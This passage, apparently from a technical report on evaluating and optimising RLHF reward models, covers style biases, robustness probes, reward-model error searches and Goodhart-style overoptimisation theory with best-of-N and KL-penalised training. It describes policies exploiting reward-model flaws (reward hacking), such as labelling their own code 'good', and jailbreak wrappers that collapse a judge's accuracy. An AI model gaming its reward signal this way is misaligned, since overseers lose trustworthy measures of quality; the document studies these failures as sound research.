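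Scores have since risen considerably. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an average of 87.1 per cent for a reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing. Even with perfect scores in the other two conditions, the model would need at least 61.3 per cent when style favours the wrong answer to reach that average, so it must do better than guessing there.

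Most of the improvement is in subjects where a model can work out the answer for itself. The new model scores 95.5 in mathematics, compared with 60.6 for Skywork's model, and 84.4 in programming, compared with 54.5, but its chat score is only 74.9, compared with 69.5. The best chat score that Wang and colleagues list is 80.4, barely above the 78.6 that SOLAR reached in 2024. The labels are also most open to dispute in chat, since a user might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one small error to a correct 40-token answer.

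### Changing one feature at a time

*RM-Bench* covers only length and formatting. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains that comparing the average scores of answers with and without another feature, such as flattery, can mislead the company because the two groups may also differ in other ways. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises typos will appear to penalise negativity.

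Asking a language model to rewrite each answer, changing one feature and nothing else, is better but still imperfect. Reber and colleagues observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever it was asked to change. Their remedy is to rewrite twice. For an answer y without the feature, the estimated effect is

r(x, y with the feature added) − r(x, y with the feature added and then removed).

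Suppose a plain answer with typos scores 1.0. The rewriter turns it into a list and corrects the typos, and the score rises to 1.8. Turning the list back into prose gives 1.5. Comparing only the first two scores would put the effect of the list at 0.8, but 0.5 of that came from the corrected typos, so the effect of the list is 0.3.

The method depends on the rewriter making the same unwanted changes in both directions, and on those changes adding to the score independently of the feature. Length is hard to test this way because a rewriter may invent claims when it pads an answer and drop facts when it shortens one. The edited answers, like answers with planted errors, may also be unlike anything the policy writes. Someone should therefore read a sample to check that the rewriter preserved the content, and the company should confirm any large effect on unedited answers that differ in the same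 way.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to exaggerate five features that a reward model might use as shortcuts: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They made 100 pairs to isolate each feature and collected three human judgements per pair. Four reward models trained on Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The margin of error for a single model on one feature is about 10 points, because each feature has only 100 pairs.

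The study also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as prompted judges. They chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time. Replacing a trained reward model with a prompted judge therefore doesn't remove the need for these checks.

### Preferences that people share

People can genuinely prefer longer or better-organised answers, so a reward model's preference for them should be compared with human choices on the same edited pairs rather than with an even split. The reward models in the same study preferred the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but they disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent of those pairs, so their bias was less severe than the first figure alone suggests.

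Correcting a preference that people share can make a reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. This reduced disagreement with people by 22.8 points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent on list structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent on flattery. Average scores on RewardBench stayed almost the same, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown either the improvements or the damage.

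The size of the score gap matters as well as its direction. If 65 per cent of raters prefer the list version of otherwise identical answers, a calibrated reward model scores that version only 0.62 higher. A gap of 2.0 would imply that 88 per cent of raters prefer lists.

Agreement with raters supports only the claim that the reward model predicts their preferences. The developer still has to decide whether preferences the raters share, such as a liking for flattery, count as quality.

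### Rewriting without changing the meaning

A reward model should rank two answers the same way after a change that doesn't affect which is better. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench and rescored ten of its leading models. The results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 show how much the type of change matters. The starting accuracies differ because each change applies to different items.

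| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase of the prompt and both answers | 91% | 75% |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95% | 73% |
| Comments calling the right code "bad" and the wrong code "good" | 93% | 22% |
| Each program followed by the other, which never runs | 93% | 15% |

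The mathematics result shows that the benchmark itself contains a shortcut. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every right answer has its final result in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one has it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats doesn't change the mathematics, but it lowered this model's accuracy by 22 points. Another model, internlm2-20b-reward, was unaffected, so its 94 per cent accuracy did not depend on the format.

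The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret because a language model wrote the paraphrases and Wu and colleagues checked only a small number by hand. Some paraphrases may have changed which answer was better. This would explain the whole fall in accuracy from 91 to 75 per cent only if it happened in about a fifth of the pairs. That seems unlikely, but a company that runs this test should have people relabel a sample of the paraphrased pairs.

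A policy trained against this reward model could learn to mark its own code "good". The code comments are therefore a reasonable test, even though ordinary policies don't write such comments and a human reviewer might also distrust a line marked "bad".

Changes to the prompt can also cause a reward model to make errors, especially if it is a prompted judge. Wu and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety rules. With one of these jailbreaks, the accuracy of Self-taught-evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter judge, fell from 91 to 8 per cent, so it nearly always chose the harmful answer over the refusal. The Skywork model's accuracy fell only from 91 to 90 per cent.

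Of the seven reward models that output a score, the most accurate one before a change lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores, by adding the squared difference between the two scores to the loss. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, this model's accuracy was 66.4 per cent before the changes and 57.7 after them. A model trained without the extra term went from 70.6 to 54.1. A company choosing by accuracy before the changes would have picked the second model, which lost more accuracy after them. When Wu and colleagues used each model to choose the best of 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the choices of the model trained with the extra term, though people might have judged differently.

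### Searching for errors

All of these tests start from a list of suspects. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to look for errors without such a list. Their method, REFORM, begins with a policy trained to write the kind of answer people prefer. At each step, it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens and picks the one that minimises

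r(x, answer so far plus the token) − α ln π(token),

where α sets how much weight plausible wording gets. The paper prints a plus sign here, which would favour implausible tokens and contradict its stated aim. If the search succeeds, it produces a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM starts from a policy trained on reversed preferences and maximises the score instead.

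Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on 512 held-out examples from each of two safety datasets, and used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that good answers were still good and bad ones still bad. The main alternative, prompting a language model to vary a list of known attributes, also found overrated bad answers. But it was poor at finding underrated good ones, which REFORM found more reliably.

Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method, REFORM, finds a reward model's failures but not the reasons for them. In one example, a user asks how to attack a financial institution. REFORM produced a refusal full of stray capital letters, which scored −1.2, while a reply with attack advice scored 2.1. The capitals may have lowered the refusal's score, but the model may instead have learned to reward compliance, since the dataset's own preferred reply also gives attack advice and scored 3.3.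 Scoring the same refusal with normal capitals would help to tell these explanations apart.

They next altered the answers in 5 per cent of the training pairs, kept the versions that the reward model misjudged, and retrained it with those versions correctly labelled. This enlarged the training set by about 10 per cent, because each pair could supply both a good and a bad variant. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell from 63.28 to 62.69 per cent on one dataset and from 68.75 to 67.01 per cent on the other, losses of 3 and 9 pairs out of 512.

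The retrained models were, on average, more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, but slightly less robust to capitalised words. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent in the version published at a computational linguistics conference. As with the paraphrase training, ordinary accuracy did not reflect the gain.

Failing to find answers that a reward model overrates is weak evidence that the model is sound. REFORM chooses each token from only five candidates, so it explores a small part of what a policy could write. With ten or more candidates, it found more overrated answers, but they were less readable.

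### Comparing reasons

When a reward model writes a critique before it judges, researchers can check its reasons more directly by comparing them with an expert's. Wang and colleagues did this with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts explained their preferences. GPT-5 broke each explanation into separate points, and the researchers kept pairs whose explanations had three to seven points. Each model under test then gave a verdict and a fixed number of reasons, such as five. Another language model matched these reasons to the expert's points, using each reason at most once. A model's rationale consistency is the average share of the expert's points that its reasons matched.

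In one pair, the user wanted advertisements for "Tips" within a limit of 100. The expert preferred answer B because answer A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded 100 characters, though the expert also noted that B did not mention playing in advance. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also preferred B. Of the expert's four points, o3 gave three and o3-mini gave none. Instead, o3-mini cited B's emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" in B's favor, and did not check A's length.

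Among the 19 models tested, o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 per cent lower. Wang and colleagues call this pattern "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide different goals. Their experiment shows only that a model can give poor reasons for a correct verdict.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same mismatch and suggests that it arises because a judge choosing between two responses can easily be right by luck, even when its reasoning is invalid. In mathematics, where there are many possible answers, invalid reasoning rarely leads to the right one.

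Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained one judge to match the experts' choices and another to match both their choices and their reasons:

| Judge | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

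After the judge was trained on verdicts alone, 62 per cent of its reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, up from 18 per cent. One would expect this if the judge had learned to pick a winner from superficial cues and justify the choice afterwards.

Even the best models recovered only about 40 per cent of the experts' points, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of those points a second expert would have listed. A judge limited to five reasons also can't recover more than 71 per cent of a seven-point list. The reasons a judge states may not be what produced its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A developer should therefore run the other tests even on judges that write good critiques.

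### Shortcuts that nobody tested

A reward model that passes tests for length, formatting and flattery may still depend on other shortcuts. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to find them automatically. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs, then filters them by testing edited answers. This produced six candidate shortcuts, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and one that few developers would have thought to test for, uncertainty expressed in numbers.

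The list of surface features to test also has to suit the model's intended use. *BiasReducer* (2026) observes that the relevant features vary between datasets, so a model that passes on general chat may fail on medical questions. Fixing a known bias is not enough either, because *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure elsewhere.

There is some evidence that training a reward model to withstand one kind of change to its inputs also helps it withstand others. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on paraphrases, but the average accuracy it lost to all the other changes also fell, from 15.9 to 8.3 points on ordinary chat pairs. They could measure this because they had not trained on those other changes. A company that retrains its reward model after a failed probe should likewise keep several kinds of probe out of the training data.

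## Why a small test error can grow when a policy is optimised

A reward model that passes every probe for shortcuts will still make some mistakes. Held-out accuracy averages those mistakes over the answers in the test set, which mostly come from the starting policy or similar models. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly because the reward model overrates them. The trained policy's answers therefore include a larger share of overrated ones than the test set did. The harm this does depends on which answers the reward model misjudges, which held-out accuracy doesn't measure.

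### Errors that behave like random noise

In the mildest case, the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise that has nothing to do with an answer's quality, and both follow normal distributions. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the starting policy's answers to a prompt. If a developer picks two of these answers at random, the gap in true reward and the gap in proxy reward also have a correlation of ρ. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both gaps have the same sign, which happens with probability

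accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Wen, Lou and colleagues wrote this relationship as an integral and solved it numerically in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). The formula above is a standard result for normal distributions and gives the same values.

In this model, only part of a high score reflects true reward. If an answer scores s above the average, its true reward is on average ρ²s above the average. Here ρ² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true reward, and the rest comes from noise.

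| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Share of the proxy's gain that is real (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.59 | 35% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 90% |

At 75 per cent accuracy, noise in the score varies as much as quality does, so half of any rise in the score comes from better answers and half from picking answers that happened to have favourable noise.

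Picking the best of 1,000 answers with a perfect reward model raises the true reward by 3.24 standard deviations on average. A model with 75 per cent accuracy raises it by 2.29, or 71 per cent as much. In general, this fraction is ρ, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards. But the proxy reward rises by 4.58 on the same scale, so a developer who trusted the scores would expect twice the improvement that users get.

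Extra samples soon bring little benefit, even with a perfect reward model. The highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most sqrt(2 ln N) standard deviations on average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses this classical result to bound what any selection method can achieve. Going from a thousand samples to a million raises the bound only from 3.7 to 5.3 standard deviations.

The accuracy in these formulas is the reward model's agreement with the true reward on random pairs of the policy's answers, so a developer can't simply insert a benchmark score. Noisy votes make the benchmark score lower than this accuracy, and test pairs with one clearly good and one clearly bad answer make the score higher.

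Under these assumptions the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, however hard the developer optimises. Gao and colleagues drew attention to this because, in their simulations, the reward that stood in for the true reward rose and then fell. Independent normal noise can't produce that pattern, so some other kind of error must have been present.

Nor is it enough to let the noise depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied true rewards and errors that are jointly normal but correlated. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, the average true reward is then close to

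m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

This decreases as m rises only if a + c is negative, in which case proxy and true reward are negatively correlated and accuracy is below 50 per cent. So as long as everything is jointly normal, optimising against a reward model that is more accurate than guessing will keep improving the policy.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the correlation between proxy and true reward among answers above the threshold shrinks towards zero as m rises. A developer who tests a reward model only on the answers it scores highest may therefore find that it ranks them little better than chance, even though optimising against it is still worthwhile.

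### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of the law into four variants. Answer length illustrates most of them.

- **Regressional:** the score contains noise, and optimisation selects for the noise as well as for quality. This is the mild case above.
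- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the training data. If every training answer had fewer than 400 words and longer ones were better, the reward model may also prefer an answer of 4,000 words, which no user wants.
- **Causal:** a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.
- **Adversarial:** the policy actively manipulates the reward model.

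Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in their simulations mainly to the extremal variant. They expected the causal variant to look much like noise in their results, and thought their models were too weak to behave adversarially. They warned that their findings might not hold for models that could.

Accuracy can't distinguish these variants. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, the true reward barely fell with some reward models and clearly fell with others, even though the models had similar accuracy.

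### A flaw in one answer out of a thousand

The meaningless strings of optics terms from the example about the colour of the sky are an extremal case simple enough to calculate. As before, they make up one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses, and the reward model gives them its highest scores. On all other responses, the reward model is 75 per cent accurate and its noise is normally distributed.

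A test set of 5,000 pairs has 10,000 responses, of which about ten will be flawed. These lower the expected accuracy from 75 to 74.85 per cent, a drop far smaller than the 1.2-point margin of error. The ten wrong verdicts are also hard to notice among the roughly 1,250 the model would get wrong anyway. Sorting the wrong verdicts by score gap takes very little work and will bring these ten to the top if flawed responses score far above ordinary ones.

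The next table is for a developer who uses best-of-N. It gives true reward in standard deviations from the average ordinary answer, with a flawed answer set at 5 below that average.

| N | Chance of returning a flawed answer | Average true reward without the flaw | Average true reward with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.25 | 1.15 |
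| 64 | 6.2% | 1.66 | 1.24 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 2.00 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | −2.32 |

With the flaw, the true reward peaks at around N = 40 and then falls. At N = 1,000 the results are much worse than with no selection. The proxy reward rises throughout. This is overoptimisation, caused by an error that changed the test accuracy by 0.15 points.

The error grows because optimisation makes some answers more likely. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, so users see a flaw with frequency f on at most a share N × f of prompts. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit. If one in 1,000 of the starting policy's answers is flawed, a policy that writes only flawed answers makes them 1,000 times as likely, and its KL divergence from the starting policy can be as low as ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats.

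A much smaller change in the policy can also do damage. A policy that writes flawed answers 10 per cent of the time can have a KL divergence from the starting policy of as little as 0.37 nats, less than the 0.64 nats that the usual formula gives for best-of-4. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy has avoided the flaw.

A small reward-model error can still grow when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by e^(gap/β), where the gap is how far the flawed answer outscores the others and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 0.1 per cent of the starting policy's responses are flawed, all ordinary answers score the same, and β = 0.5. A gap of 2.0 then makes 5 per cent of responses flawed, and a gap of 3.5 makes 52 per cent flawed, although pairwise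 accuracy is the same in both cases.

### How many clean answers would be enough

Suppose a developer checks 10,000 responses from the starting policy and finds no flaws. At 95 per cent confidence, this result cannot rule out a flaw rate as high as 0.03 per cent, because at that rate the check would still find no flaws about 5 per cent of the time. With best-of-1,000 sampling, the same rate would put at least one flawed response among the 1,000 samples on 26 per cent of prompts.

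To be equally confident that best-of-1,000 fails on no more than 1 per cent of prompts, the developer would need about 300,000 clean responses, compared with about 4,800 for best-of-16. The number needed grows in proportion to N, so a test set that is large enough when N is small can be far too small when N is large.

Labelling different responses would require fewer labels. The developer can run best-of-1,000 on 100 prompts, which means generating and scoring 100,000 responses, and have people check only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. If one response in a thousand has the flaw, about 63 of the 100 checked responses will have it. If none of the 100 has the flaw, the failure rate of best-of-1,000 is probably below 3 per cent, a much stronger conclusion than 10,000 random responses allow.

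Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, put this idea on a mathematical footing. They proved a limit on regret for a policy trained with a KL penalty. In the notation used here, with β as the price of movement, it is

regret ≤ (1/(2β)) × coverage factor × variance of the reward model's error.

Regret here includes the KL penalty, and the error variance is taken over the answers that experts label. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an answer's probability under a policy to its probability in the labelled set. The policies considered range from the one trained on the proxy to the one that training on the true reward would give. When the labelled answers come from the starting policy and optimisation leads to the strings of optics terms, this ratio can approach 1,000, so regret can be large even when the error variance is tiny.

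To keep the factor small, Dandapanthula and colleagues propose labelling answers from an "envelope" distribution, which starts from a policy already optimised against the current reward model and gives extra weight to answers that this policy rarely writes. They compare this with labelling the starting policy's answers, using a simple model with many distinct flawed answers, where labelling a flawed answer corrects the reward model on that answer alone. If 100 flawed answers together make up one response in a thousand, 70,000 labels on the starting policy's responses would still miss about half of them. By their theorem, about 1,500 labels from the envelope are enough to find all 100 with 95 per cent probability, provided the optimisation is strong enough to expose them. A real reward model would generalise from one correction to similar answers, so the gap should be smaller in practice.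 In their experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy, correcting the reward model with envelope samples reduced exploitation of its errors, while using ordinary samples didn't.

### What low test error can guarantee

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved general results about when a low test error guarantees a good policy. They measure regret on a scale from 0, for the best possible policy, to 1, for the worst. Their test error, ε, is the average absolute difference between the learned and true reward, divided by the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe for a given ε and regret limit L if every reward model with an error of at most ε on that distribution leads to a policy with regret below L.

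Two of their results seem to contradict each other unless one watches the order of the choices:

- Take any distribution that gives every prompt and answer some probability, and any regret limit above zero. There is then an ε small enough to make that distribution safe.
- Fix ε and L first. However small ε is, a distribution is unsafe if some policy with regret of at least L writes only answers whose total probability under the distribution is below ε.

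In the first result, the required ε depends on the distribution. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the proofs, an ε below about 0.7 × L × the probability of the least likely prompt and answer is sometimes enough, but the guarantee can require an even smaller one. An ε that small is unattainable in practice for language models. A 100-token answer in which every token had a 50 per cent chance has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a model could write far less likely answers.

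The second result describes the situation developers are actually in, where they have measured a test error and want to know what it permits. The proof uses the same mechanism as the rare flaw. A reward model can be exactly right everywhere except on the bad policy's answers, which it gives the top score. Those answers are so rare in the data that the average error stays below ε, but the bad policy still scores highest under this reward model.

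Choosing better test data may not help. Suppose harmful answers come in 100 distinct styles, and a policy that used any one of them would have high regret. The probabilities of the 100 styles add up to at most 1, so at least one style has a probability of 1 per cent or less in any dataset. A reward model can therefore overrate that style and still have an average error of only 1 per cent. Fluri's summary gives an example of such a style, a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. More generally, if there are at least 1/ε such policies with no answers in common, an average error of ε can't rule out high regret under any data distribution.

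Fluri and colleagues obtained similar results for training with a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, usually the starting one:

- For any distribution that covers every prompt and answer, and any fixed penalty, a small enough ε guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. This holds only if the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward, and the guarantee is of some improvement, not of low regret.
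- If one fixes ε, the penalty and a regret limit below 1, distributions that give too little probability to the answers of a worst possible policy are still unsafe. These answers must be rarer than in the case without a penalty, by a factor that depends on the penalty.
- Comparisons between the starting policy's own answers are unsafe for RLHF with a KL penalty if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to write.

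The last condition probably holds for most language models, since they assign almost all their probability to a tiny fraction of possible answers. However, for a given dataset, a developer can always make the penalty strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point. This limits the damage from errors but also limits any improvement.

These worst-case results show that a reward model can have low test error even when the policy that maximises it is disastrous, but they don't show that training is likely to produce such a model. Fluri acknowledges this in a summary of the work and leaves open how many real failures the worst case explains. For training without a penalty, the researchers also found exact conditions for a distribution to be safe, but developers can't use them as a test because checking them requires knowing the true reward.

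### Light and heavy tails

The size of the errors matters as well as their frequency. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that whether a KL penalty can keep the reward model's errors under control depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. The normal distribution has a light tail.

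If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To build it, pick a very high score t and make answers above t appear with probability 1/t. These answers alone then contribute at least 1 to the average score. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare they were:

| Score t | New frequency of answers above t | KL cost if their old frequency was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if their old frequency was e^(−t) (light tail) |
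|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 nats | 1.00 nats |

With the heavy-tailed error, the policy gets the same increase in score while barely moving from its starting point. If the true reward has a light tail, a policy so close to the starting one can't be noticeably better, so practically all of the increase is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training will find such a policy, because many other policies also score highly and the training process determines which one results.

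If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. This extends the mild case beyond normal distributions. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when the true reward has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison.

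Kwa and colleagues then examined two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. Its scores on Llama's responses, which are closer to what a policy would write, were approximately normal.

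Random samples provide little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores too highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it for 1 per cent of responses would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search all possible sequences, and the models they tested are now old.

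This is reassuring about catastrophic Goodhart but not about the rare flaw. If a reward model's scores can't exceed 10, their distribution has a light tail by definition, but best-of-1,000 sampling will still return a worthless answer whenever it draws one that scores 10. A flaw that occurs in one in 10,000 responses would also appear, on average, fewer than two times in a sample of 16,000.

The assumption that error is independent of true reward fails here, because a flawed answer has both a large error and a low true reward. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, and they think this dependence explains why Gao and colleagues still saw the true reward fall. They also mention that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' earlier work may have had heavier tails.

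An example from their paper shows how little the error needs to depend on the true reward for optimisation to stop helping. The true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the average. For the answers in between, it adds normal noise with mean zero and variance 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers when the noise is large and positive, so the average true reward can't keep rising. The paper gives the limit of that average as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling answers need the least noise to reach a very high score. With either limit, further optimisation stops helping, although the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

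Optimising a policy can lower the true reward when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and depends on the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed such a case, in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst answers. The average true reward in their example is 1 before optimisation and falls towards 0, the lowest possible value, as the proxy reward rises.

### Errors that do little harm

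All these results concern the best policy according to the proxy, or answers with extremely high scores. Reinforcement learning only moves towards such a policy, and it usually stops before reaching it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied the path that training takes under policy gradient, the standard family of reinforcement learning methods for language models. They found that many of the reward model's errors barely affect training.

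In their analysis, the policy gives each answer a number called a logit, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that number. Policy gradient changes the logit at a rate equal to the answer's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far the answer's score exceeds the policy's current average. This is exact when every answer has its own parameters; otherwise, similar answers also influence one another. An answer that scores below the starting average generally loses probability, so an error in its score matters little unless the answer is in fact one of the best. A reward model that misranks two bad answers therefore loses test accuracy without harming the policy.

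Errors on improbable answers also matter little at first, because the policy rarely writes them. Let f be the starting probability of all the answers that the reward model misjudges, Δ the largest error on them, B the length of the longest vector that represents an answer and T the training time, roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Shang and colleagues proved that training on the proxy and training on the true reward give policies within a distance δ of each other up to time T if

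f ≤ 2δ / (Δ × e^(10B²T)).

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of answers. The guarantee weakens quickly with time. For a one-in-a-thousand flaw, with Δ = 2, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee lasts only until T = 0.23.

The true delay can be much longer. In the simplest version of their model, the policy chooses between an ordinary answer with a score of 0 and a flawed one with a score of 1, and it starts by writing the flawed one 0.1 per cent of the time. Solving the equations gives:

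| Training time | Share of flawed answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 250 | 0.2% |
| 400 | 0.5% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 506 | 50% |
| 513 | 90% |

The flaw is almost invisible for most of the run, then takes over within a few per cent of the total time. A developer who sees almost nothing wrong at 400 and therefore continues to 513 will end up with a ruined policy. Real training may be faster or slower, since Shang and colleagues assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a neural network. A network that learns to write flawed answers to one prompt may also start writing them for others.

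Some reward model errors even help the policy improve. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and everything else has a reward of −1. With accurate rewards, the mediocre answer's logit initially grows about 175 times as fast as the best one's, mostly because the policy produces the mediocre answer so much more often. Soon the policy produces little else, and the best answer becomes even rarer. Shang and colleagues proved that this can delay progress for an arbitrarily long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. By the same mechanism, giving a common bad answer a middling score can delay progress, even if the reward model still ranks the best answer first.

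These protections don't apply to best-of-N sampling. Policy gradient training averages over many answers, so a rare flawed answer has little effect. Best-of-N picks the single highest-scoring answer, so a flawed answer that the reward model scores above the others is chosen whenever it is sampled. Best-of-N also has no gradual training period in which the flaw stays small, so the first user is as exposed to it as any later one.

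The helpful error also becomes harmful under best-of-16 sampling. With accurate rewards, best-of-16 would return the mediocre answer on about 96 per cent of prompts and the best one on 1.6 per cent. If the reward model scores the mediocre answer at −1, that answer ties with the bad ones. Best-of-16 then returns it on only about 20 per cent of prompts, and most users get a bad answer. A developer who validates a reward model for a short reinforcement learning run should therefore test it again before using it to choose among hundreds of samples.

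## Measuring how far a reward model can be optimised

Theory explains how overoptimisation can happen, but not when it will start for a particular reward model. To find out, a developer has to optimise policies by different amounts and measure the quality of each one's outputs.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far a reward model can be optimised by training several policies against an earlier version of theirs, with KL penalties of different strengths. Human labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from its starting point wrote long, poor, quirky summaries, though they still gave the gist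 of the post. The team's final policies, trained against a later reward model, had diverged by only 14 and 18 nats.

The size of the KL penalty coefficient, β, is a poor guide to how far a policy will move. In the same project, halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19 nats, so developers should measure each policy's divergence directly.

ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, has the same problem as learned reward models. When Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N to optimise it, summary quality peaked sooner than with their reward models, and at a much lower level.

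### Replacing the raters with a gold reward model

Measuring such a curve with human judges is expensive because each point needs its own policy and comparisons. Suppose two policies win 60 and 58 per cent of comparisons with the same reference answers. Each policy needs about 4,600 comparisons for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, so a curve with ten policies would take 46,000. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers about $300 per 1,000 comparisons for *AlpacaFarm*. At that price, the curve for a single reward model would cost about $14,000.

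Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the gold reward model and defined its scores as the true reward. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers held out 10 per cent of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

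They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model can score any number of answers with little effort, they could measure the whole curve for many proxies and test best-of-N with up to 60,000 samples per prompt.

### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gain in gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

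- best-of-N: gain = d(a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b differ between proxies and between methods. In the best-of-N formula, a is the initial rate at which quality improves, and b determines how soon the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues think it probably fails for very light optimisation.

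The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about best-of-147:

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
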